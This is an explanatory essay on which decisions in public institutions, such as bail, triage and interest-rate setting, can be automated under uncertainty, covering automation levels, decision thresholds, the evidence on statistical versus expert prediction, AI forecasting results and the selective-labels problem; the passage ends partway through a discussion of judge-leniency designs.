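# Which High-Stakes Decisions in Public Institutions Can Be Automated Under Uncertainty

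## What does it mean to automate a decision role?

A decision role is a post whose holder has authority to choose among a fixed set of actions on behalf of an institution. Tax inspectors, parole boards and asylum officers hold such roles. Governments have automated parts of this work since at least the early 1990s, mostly in routine matters like benefits and fines. It is harder to say how far automation can go when the stakes are high and nobody knows for certain what each action will lead to.

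A central bank's interest-rate committee works under those conditions. Its members read figures on prices, jobs, wages and credit, along with forecasts and reports from businesses, then raise, hold or cut the rate. A triage nurse in an emergency department looks at the patient, asks what happened, takes a pulse and blood pressure, and assigns an urgency category, which determines how soon the patient sees a doctor. A bail judge reads the charge sheet and the defendant's criminal record, hears arguments from both sides, and, often within a few minutes, either releases the defendant, perhaps with conditions, or orders detention until trial.

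People in all of these roles take in a great deal of information and give a very short answer. The short list of options makes automation easier, but mostly for parts of the job that were never the hardest. The roles still look well suited to automation, since a computer can read more than a person can and a program can easily pick one option out of three.

### The parts of a decision role

Before a bail judge can decide, someone has to gather information about the charge, the defendant's record, and whether he has a job and an address. The judge uses this information to predict what will happen after release, chiefly whether the defendant will come back to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. To choose an action, the judge also needs value weights, or how much one kind of error or outcome counts against another. In bail, this means weighing jailing someone who would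 have come back against freeing someone who would not. The judge then gives reasons, which the defendant can contest. Later, at least in principle, somebody reviews how the decisions turned out and corrects the practice.

In engineering research on how people work with machines, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a similar list of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It proposes that designers decide separately how far to automate each one. The list omits value weights and reasons, which is understandable for machinery whose purpose nobody disputes, but a public office has to add both.

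Governments have automated different combinations of these parts. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) describes software that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to categorize reports of workplace injuries from over 200,000 businesses, and a tool that the Federal Communications Commission used to work through 22 million public comments on its net-neutrality rules. Both were used to gather information, not to choose policy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an algorithm supplied a prediction in the form of a risk score, and the judge did the rest of the sentencing. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed the judge to consult the score because it was not the "determinative factor" in the sentence.

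The reverse arrangement also exists. *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) cites a 2002 account of Dutch agencies that fully automated their handling of minor traffic offences and student grants. A speeding fine requires almost no prediction, because a camera measures the speed, the law sets the penalty, and a computer sends the bill. A hospital could also leave every triage decision to its nurses and automate only the review, using a program that lists the patients whom nurses told to wait and who later turned out to be gravely ill. We therefore learn very little from hearing that an office "uses AI" unless we also know which part of the decision process it has automated.

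### From decision support to full automation

Software can take over the choice of action to varying degrees. Røhl, who interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration, describes a continuum from systems that present data to an official, through systems that suggest a decision, to systems that decide without an official's involvement. Coglianese and Lai distinguish systems by the force of their output, which may be one input to a human decision, a default that stands unless a person overrides it, or a final decision subject only to judicial review. Combining these two accounts and applying them to bail gives the following steps.

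| Step | What the software does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Collects the record and displays it | Predicts, weighs and decides |
| Advice | Adds a risk score or a suggested action | Decides, with the suggestion in view |
| Default | Issues an order that takes effect at a set hour | May override the order before then |
| Full automation | Issues an order that takes effect at once | Approves nothing in the individual case; a court may reverse the order later |

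Information and advice both count as decision support: the algorithm at most advises, and a person decides. Full automation means that the algorithm's output takes effect without a person approving the individual case. The default is the slippery step. If the judge reads every file before the deadline, a default works much like advice. If three hundred orders come through in an afternoon and nobody opens them, it is full automation with an unused override button. (Statutes define an automated decision in their own ways, and an institution can also mix the steps by deferral, a rule by which the algorithm passes chosen cases to a person and decides the rest.)

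An early scale of this kind came from Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machinery. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme that sorts an organisation's own AI agents by risk, links their work to the later levels of driving automation that are now central to the regulation of self-driving cars. The scheme bases its own levels on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks AI agents, software systems that take actions in some environment, by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver of risky steps, and finally an observer who monitors the agent.

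Feng and colleagues argue that a system's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. In public offices, a model that predicts better than a judge gives the judge a good reason to use its predictions, but that doesn't settle who should set the weights or answer for the result. People often overlook this and infer that the judge should step aside. Feng and colleagues think the lowest level of autonomy suits high-stakes expert work, where an agent's mistakes can do serious harm and an absent user makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Their scale is incomplete for public institutions because it ranks systems by the user's role, and the defendant, who has the most to lose at a bail hearing, isn't the user.

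### The decision threshold

The relation between prediction, weights and action can be stated exactly when there are only two actions. Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain, and the choice is whether to send her for a heart test immediately. Let *p* be the probability that she is having a heart attack. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, which is testing a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and *M* the harm from a miss, which is not testing a patient who is. Harm can include pain, delay, death or money spent. Correct decisions count as zero harm.

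If the hospital tests, it errs only when there is no heart attack, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't test, it errs only when there is one, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Testing is the better choice whenever

(1 − *p*) × *F* ≤ *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* ≤ *p* × (*F* + *M*), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the estimated probability above which an institution should act. Ling and Sheng (2008) derive it in this form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. They also show that the cost of correct decisions can be set to zero without loss of generality, because *F* and *M* can stand for how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Medicine uses the same formula, written as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating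 a sick patient and corresponds to *M*, and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one and corresponds to *F*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this version to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer.

Suppose a missed heart attack counts 50 times as much as a needless test. The threshold for testing is then 1/51, or about 2%. If it counts 10 times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 5% probability of a heart attack would get the test under the first weighting but not the second.

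Suppose there are a thousand such patients, fifty of whom are having a heart attack. Testing everyone means 950 needless tests, and testing no one means fifty missed heart attacks. If a hospital considers one miss as bad as 50 needless tests, the fifty misses are equivalent to 2,500 needless tests, and testing everyone is better. At 10 to 1 they are equivalent to 500, and testing no one is better. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same software, get the same 5% risk estimate for the same woman, and treat her differently without either being mistaken about medicine.

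A hospital can be right to test a patient even when it knows she is 95% likely to be fine. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) writes that the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making is that it can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. His example is a bank that declines a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. In bail decisions, the weights may well favor releasing a defendant who will probably abscond. If wrongly detaining someone counts three times as much as wrongly releasing someone, the threshold for detention is a 3/4 chance of absconding, so a defendant with a 60% chance is released.

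By the same formula, any threshold *t* implies that a miss counts (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as a false alarm. A hospital that tests patients whose risk is 5% or higher is therefore acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad, even if nobody there has ever said so. Standard classification software uses a 50% threshold, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Ling and Sheng note that the field usually takes the weights of the two errors as given, and that when nobody knows them, practitioners can set them by rarity. If 2% of patients have the condition, a miss then counts 49 times as much as a false alarm, so a value judgement rests on how common the condition is. Many guidelines call a five-year recurrence risk above 30% high for patients who have had a blood clot, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone calculated such cut-offs.

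The same paper notes that the classic formula is little used in clinics, partly because its thresholds looked implausible compared with what doctors do, and suggests that people have misapplied it. When the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as another clot, the formula counts the event twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. The paper's replacement formula multiplies the risk of harm from treatment by how much the patient minds that harm relative to the event, then divides by the share of events that treatment prevents. The patient should be treated when the risk of the event exceeds the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. Someone who minds a bleed exactly as much as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5%. Someone who minds a bleed twice as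 much should take it only above 5%, so a single threshold for a whole hospital would go against the preferences of at least one of them.

A decision with more possible actions needs more thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, gives a doctor the option to test before treating and derives two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one she treats without a test, and in between she tests. The same principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss applies to a rate committee with its three options, but the committee has to weigh degrees of inflation and unemployment, while the hospital faces a yes-or-no question.

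### What a short list of actions makes easier

A choice between two actions, with two possible states of the world, has only four possible outcomes, which makes it easy to specify, test and audit, unlike a role whose output is, say, a negotiated treaty. An institution can test a rule by running it over old cases and counting how often it would have acted, though the institution may not know what would have happened to people the rule would have treated differently. An outsider can audit the results by checking whether similar cases got the same answer.

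But having only a few categories to choose from doesn't make the nurse's prediction about her patient any easier. Nor does it make it easier to agree on the weights, and software may make that agreement harder for an institution. Coglianese and Lai stress that a machine-learning system needs a mathematically defined objective. "Fairness" and "reasonableness" are too vague to optimise, and an agency must put a number on any trade-off between accuracy and proportionality, for which it should have direction from statute and input from society. Human officials can act without agreeing on such a number or stating it. Members of a rate committee, for example, can vote for the same cut while disagreeing about how much unemployment a point of inflation is worth.

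They count the forced precision as a gain for accountability. That seems right but incomplete, because a precise weight makes no one accountable if a contractor picked it and nobody published it.

Automating a decision role can also make it easier to audit. According to Ling and Sheng, doubling the prior probability of a feared event has the same effect on decisions as doubling the weight given to missing it. A judge who detains a great many defendants may dread reoffending more than her colleagues do, or may overestimate how likely it is, and auditors can't tell which from a tally of her decisions. They can tell with an algorithm that stores its probability estimate and its decision threshold separately.

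This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Elkan observes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Such a model might estimate a 0.5% risk for a patient whose true risk is 5%, and a hospital with a 2% threshold would then send her home even if the model had ranked her correctly. Elkan proposes keeping the ranking and choosing the cut-off by testing different values on real cases.

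### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The threshold formula requires a value for *p*, and sometimes there is no good estimate. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't, which is now called Knightian uncertainty. Risk is measurable because the spread of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under Knightian uncertainty there is no such group, usually because the situation is nearly unique. An emergency department can count how many of its past chest-pain patients had heart attacks, but a rate committee in the first weeks of a pandemic has almost no similar cases to count. Coglianese and Lai give the example of a forecasting model that does well in stable times and fails in a pandemic recession, though they add that human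 judgement can fail then too. Knight did not think the distinction was absolute, since even a person's hunches show some regularity when there are enough of them to group. He also noticed that people facing a single decision still turn their opinion into odds and treat it like any other probability. Software does this too, but less visibly, because the formula gives the same action for a *p* of 5% whether that figure is based on ten thousand patients or on almost nothing.

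## When do statistical models judge better than experts?

When an office has records of similar past cases, it can estimate a probability by asking an expert who has seen many such cases or by fitting a formula to the records. Social scientists have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and formulas have usually done as well as experts or better. Many clinicians have never accepted this finding, partly because it sounds broader than it is.

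### The comparison from Burgess to Grove

The sociologist Ernest Burgess ran one of the first tests, using parole cases. Working with the Illinois Parole Board, he picked out 21 factors for each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

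Burgess also compared his score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the score. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The score only matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, but a different psychiatrist was better each time. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

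The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, count about 20 studies, with outcomes that ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl used "clinical" to mean any informal judgement that a specialist makes in her head. As Recht stresses, his question covered only predictions with a few possible outcomes and data that could go into a formula. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

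In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude linear models tend to beat experts. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the products. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past outcomes, but Dawes gave every fact the same weight, or drew the weights at random and fixed only whether each fact counted for or against. Burgess's parole score is a model of this kind. On this account, experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at adding them up.

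*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known meta-analysis comparing the two methods in studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate, and they substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht breaks down the 136 comparisons in the 2000 paper and those in a smaller 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues.

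| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

"Better" in the first row means a lead of about five percentage points or more. The most common result in that row is a near tie, so it is more accurate to say that experts rarely beat formulas than that formulas beat experts. When the two tie, the formula is still cheaper, since nobody has to pay a psychologist for each case.

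*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have seldom examined the accuracy of probability estimates. They mostly checked predictions of who was ill and who wasn't. This gap matters for the decision threshold because a formula can outperform experts at such predictions and still give poor probabilities, like the classifiers that Elkan described.

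### Why consistency wins

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested how much this consistency improves accuracy, in an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe. He had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their results on a personality test. For each clinician, he then built a statistical model that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. On a new set of cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

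This result is strange because Goldberg fitted the models to the clinicians' opinions, not to the true diagnoses. Each model copied one clinician's habits but applied them consistently. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that inconsistency had made the clinicians' judgments much less accurate, and they cite a later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the same effect across many studies.

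Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). They distinguish bias, which is error in a shared direction, from noise, which is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. Noise arises because some people are harsher than their colleagues across the board, because people disagree about which cases deserve harshness, and because one person may judge the same file differently on different days. Their best-known measurement comes from an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives typically expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average quote, but the median difference was 55%, which is the gap between quotes of £7,250 and £12,750 for the same risk. Such errors don't cancel out, since the company loses the customers it overcharges and loses money on those it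 undercharges.

Inconsistency can lower an expert's accuracy even without bias or ignorance. Suppose a simple rule for yes-or-no predictions is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. An official believes in the same rule, but in 200 cases, scattered at random, she is tired or distracted and reaches the opposite answer. The rule would have been right in 160 of those cases and wrong in 40, so she loses 160 correct answers and gains 40. That leaves her with 680 correct answers, an accuracy of 68% compared with the rule's 80%.

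If the rule is right with probability *a* and the official departs from it at random in a share *d* of cases, her accuracy falls by *d* × (2*a* − 1). When *a* is 80%, departing from the rule in one case out of twelve lowers her accuracy by five percentage points, enough to count as a win for the formula in Recht's breakdown. Institutions can also reduce noise without a formula, by averaging several people's judgments. For numerical estimates, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise. Averaging the estimates of four independent people cuts that variance to a quarter, though institutions rarely pay four people to read each file.

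Recht thinks the formula's victory is close to guaranteed by the way researchers keep score. Suppose a share *q* of the people with a certain set of recorded facts go on to reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. The group's average score is

*q* × (*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

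A lower score is better, and the forecaster can't change the last term. The best possible forecast is *p* = *q*, the group's own rate, and any other forecast adds (*p* − *q*)² to the score. The way to find *q* is to count past cases. So when everybody uses the same recorded facts and judges by averages, a statistical rule should do best, provided that future cases resemble past ones.

The argument is sound, but a public office may not accept its terms. Recht notes that a judge or a family doctor may consider benefits that no score includes, and that people care more about what happens to them than about the average. That objection concerns the value weights and is not a reason to think the judge predicts better.

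### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgment but mostly agreed. Kahneman began as a sceptic. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He stayed confident even after the training school's figures showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had spent his career studying people like fire commanders, who size up a burning building and act on the first workable plan that comes to mind, usually successfully.

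Herbert Simon viewed intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something in memory. Recognition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, and a commander who has attended many fires has learned some of them. The public has no such signs for predicting a share price, because the price would already reflect them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is sound, since skilled and worthless hunches feel the same to the person who has them.

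Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether experience had produced real skill. Livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts did well. Court judges, psychiatrists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers did badly. Nurses and physicians were on both lists, which they think is normal because most professionals are expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Experiments on predicting reoffending fit the pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that people did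 considerably worse in studies that gave them no immediate feedback. Bail judges and rate committees don't get immediate feedback either. A rate committee waits many months to see what a change did, and then sees the effect mixed up with everything else that happened in the economy.

Experts can judge well under these conditions and still do worse than a formula, because a regular environment helps the formula too. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the disagreement between their two schools to different standards of comparison. Klein's colleagues compare an expert with other people in the profession, while Kahneman's compare her with the best model. An experienced clinician can easily outperform novices but lose to the model.

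The best argument for relying on experts is that they can notice cues nobody has recorded. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them about particular babies, they found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers used these cues in a training course. They could presumably have put them into a formula too, but only after the nurses had noticed them.

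### The broken leg

Meehl gave his own example of a fact that the formula lacks. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put his chance of going near zero.

Meehl granted that clinicians might be good at spotting such cases, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed to have found one. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions that are right in 90% of ordinary cases, and ten cases in 1,000 involve a broken leg that makes it wrong. An expert who reverses the formula in only those ten cases gains ten correct predictions. If she also reverses it in 40 ordinary cases because she feels sure they are special, she corrects four wrong predictions but makes 36 right ones wrong. Overall, she ends up with 22 fewer correct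 predictions than the formula alone. If both kinds of error count equally, reversing predictions improves accuracy only when the expert is right more than half the times she does it, and here she is right 14 times out of 50.

The evidence on how often experts manage this is mostly indirect, and it is unfavorable to them. If they regularly found real broken legs and few false ones, they should outperform the formula when they have more information than it does. In Meehl's studies they had more information and still did worse, and *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* reports the same of the wider literature. Records of what happens when officials override an algorithm are a more direct test.

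The extra facts can still be useful. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from an algorithm's training data, there is reason to think no algorithm can make them unnecessary. The paper adds that the useful question for an institution is often whether human judgement improves the best algorithm it can deploy, and that an expert can improve it despite being less accurate on average.

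### What language models change

Until recently, a formula could use only what somebody had turned into numbers or categories. Recht recalls that as late as 1986 Meehl described computers as barely able to recognise printed characters. A large language model can read a nurse's note that mentions a plaster cast. This removes one of the expert's old advantages, but only when the broken leg is recorded somewhere in the file.

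Forecasting tournaments give the best evidence of how well the models use what they read. Entrants give probabilities for future events, such as elections or the price of oil, and nobody can look up the answers. In 2024 the models were mediocre. On ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, the best had Brier scores of 0.122 to 0.136, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096. (Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.)

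The gap has since narrowed quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, a team of the top bots, AI programs that forecast without human help, competed against a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still won narrowly, and nine of the ten beat every bot individually, but the difference between the teams was within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37).

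Bots' forecasts are noisy too, and their makers reduce the noise as one would with human forecasts, by combining several. The tournament's winning bot combines the results of several runs. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2, but there were so few questions that the difference may be due to chance.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from those. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects to this old baseline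 and adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Both objections are fair, but the reply's claim that Metaculus's professional forecasters lead the bots "by a large margin" no longer fits the spring result.

Good Judgment also suspects the bots of copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that as of August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the market price on market questions. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than staying close to the market price, but an official who faces a new kind of decision usually has no market to consult.

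On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, a Texan named Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer cup, though that was a simpler system.

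The win is weaker evidence than the spring match, because the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the right answer for longest, which favors a program that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches. Even so, he now thinks the bots are close to human performance, mainly because they can do a week of his research in half an hour. He finds that, like people, they are sometimes overconfident and sometimes wrong about basic probability.

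The cup's questions ran for four months at most, and nobody has had time to test the bots properly over several years. A more serious limit for making decisions is that most tournament questions ask what will happen, while an official has to know what will happen if she chooses one action over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts consulted for the piece thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters there. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official about causes. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so a forecaster can be right that inflation will be high if the bank raises rates, even if the increase causes none of it.

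## Which kinds of uncertainty can an algorithm cope with?

Besides mistaking a central bank's response for a cause, a forecaster with a good record can mislead an official because it has too little data, because the world has changed, or because nobody ever sees some of the outcomes. In each case, the algorithm's weakness counts against automation only if an official would do better under the same conditions. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites several researchers who think that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a human in the loop, but it also notes that uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate.

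### Random variation and rare events

Algorithms can most easily handle chance in a process that repeats. Nobody can tell which 50 of 1,000 similar chest-pain patients are having heart attacks, but a hospital can estimate the 5% rate and set its decision threshold accordingly. The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 5% rate, this is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 patients and 0.2 points with 10,000. The hospital can test its model on past cases that weren't used to fit it, and if the model does badly, more data will usually help. People seldom do better here because their inconsistency adds errors.

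*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) describes the best case for AI as a single decision-maker with known objectives, rules that never change, and a fixed set of possible actions. A decision role with a short list of actions meets the last condition but may meet none of the others.

Rare events are harder for an algorithm to cope with because the records contain so few of them. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, according to figures cited in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). Even if an event has never happened in 300 cases, its true rate could still be 1%, since an event with that rate has about a 5% chance of not occurring in 300 cases.

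Rarity can also make false alarms outnumber correct ones. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a torn aorta, and a program flags 90% of those patients and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients it catches nine of the ten torn aortas and flags about 500 other people, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. That may be acceptable if the next step is a quick scan, but not if it is surgery.

An office can spot this problem by counting the events in its data before it fits a model. The usual remedy is to pool records from many hospitals or countries, which assumes that their records are similar enough to combine. An individual doctor has seen even fewer cases than the database holds, but she may still have an advantage because she knows how an aorta tears and can use that knowledge to reason about a patient unlike any she has met.

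### Regime change and people who react to the rule

In a regime change, the process that produces the data shifts and past patterns no longer hold. An office can detect this by comparing forecasts with outcomes each month, but a parole board may wait years for outcomes. The board can check sooner whether incoming cases look different from past ones. That check misses changes in what the same facts indicate, as when a cough becomes more likely to be a sign of a new disease in the first weeks of an epidemic.

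Refitting the model on recent cases helps, but it discards older data. An office with 1,000 cases a month has 120,000 from the past ten years but only 2,000 from the past two months. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends complex models for stable situations and simple ones for changing situations. He also wants researchers to test models on a different population, not only on cases set aside from the original one. According to an Informa Connect report on one of his talks, he said a flu forecast that used little more than the number of flu-related doctor visits a few weeks earlier and a year earlier did better than complicated big-data analysis.

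People can hear about a change before it appears in the data, as in the broken-leg example, except that here the change affects a whole population. But they can also cling to old habits, so this advantage is unreliable.

The rule itself can cause the change. Suppose a tax office finds that people who claim more than £10,000 in expenses often cheat, and starts auditing all of them. Cheats who learn of the rule will claim £9,900. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people choose their behaviour in light of the policy in force, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This is now called the Lucas critique. Danielsson and Uthemann quote a similar claim by the economist Charles Goodhart, known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

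The tax office might notice many claims just under £10,000. It could then audit some returns at random, or rely on facts that are hard to fake. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that a system in charge of financial stability would need to model cause and effect, including how people respond to policy, because patterns in old data can break down when the system relies on them. A patient can't lower her risk of a heart attack by studying the triage formula, but she can learn to report chest pain to get higher priority.

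People also game human officials whose habits they know. Daníelsson and colleagues think human regulators have an advantage because they can be deliberately ambiguous, while a program needs precise objectives that others can learn and exploit. In many public offices this ambiguity has a drawback, because a taxpayer can't contest a criterion that officials won't state.

### Selective labels

When a bail judge detains a defendant, the court can't find out whether he would have come back. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical court files, but the judge can also see something that isn't in the files, such as whether a relative has come to vouch for the defendant. She releases 600 and detains 400.

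| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would fail to appear if released | Rate | What the court records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 600 | 60 | 10% | 60 failures to appear |
| Detain | 400 | 160 | 40% | Nothing |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 60 failures among 600 people |

A model fitted to these records estimates a 10% risk for defendants with this file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates the risk among people whom a human has already selected, not among everyone who comes before the court. If the county detains anyone whose risk is above 20%, an algorithm deciding alone would release all 1,000 defendants. It would predict 100 failures to appear, but there would be 220.

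The model would also have passed its test, because the only past cases with outcomes are those of released defendants, and 10% is exactly right for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate true performance.

Suppose instead that the relative's presence doesn't predict whether a defendant will return, and the 400 detained defendants would also have failed to appear at a rate of 10%. Then the model is right about everyone, and the judge has detained 360 people who would have come back. The court's records are the same in both cases, so collecting more records of the same kind can't show which one is true.

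When the algorithm and the judge disagree, the court lacks the outcome only if the algorithm would release someone whom the judge detained. If the algorithm would detain someone whom the judge released, the court knows what that person did. D'Amour (2025) describes the same asymmetry in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. While consulting for a small-loans company, he could check the AI system when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it would have lent to people they had turned down.

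Judges have the same gap in their knowledge. The judge in the table never learns which of the 400 would have come back, so she can't correct a mistaken belief about relatives. But she can see the relative, who isn't in the model's data.

### Ways around the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to assume the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, those detained are no riskier than those released. This assumption fails in the table. Other methods replace it with a weaker assumption.

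One method compares lenient and strict judges. Suppose Judge A and Judge B are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. A releases 900 and B releases 600. A researcher has the algorithm detain the 300 of A's 900 it ranks riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 600 are known because A released them, so the researcher can compare them with B's 600. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method in their simulation of bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017).

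The method requires random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency, and it can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also doesn't quite test an algorithm working alone, because the 100 people A detained stay detained, so the result still depends on whatever A noticed about them.

Some studies also use differences between judges to estimate how a decision affects people's later behaviour. This method requires stricter judges to be stricter with every kind of person, at least on average. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a counterexample with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The first finds 59% of people liable, including 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. The third finds 51% liable, including 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. The first judge is stricter overall but much more lenient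 with careful people, so a study that ranks the judges by overall strictness can get the effect on careful people wrong.

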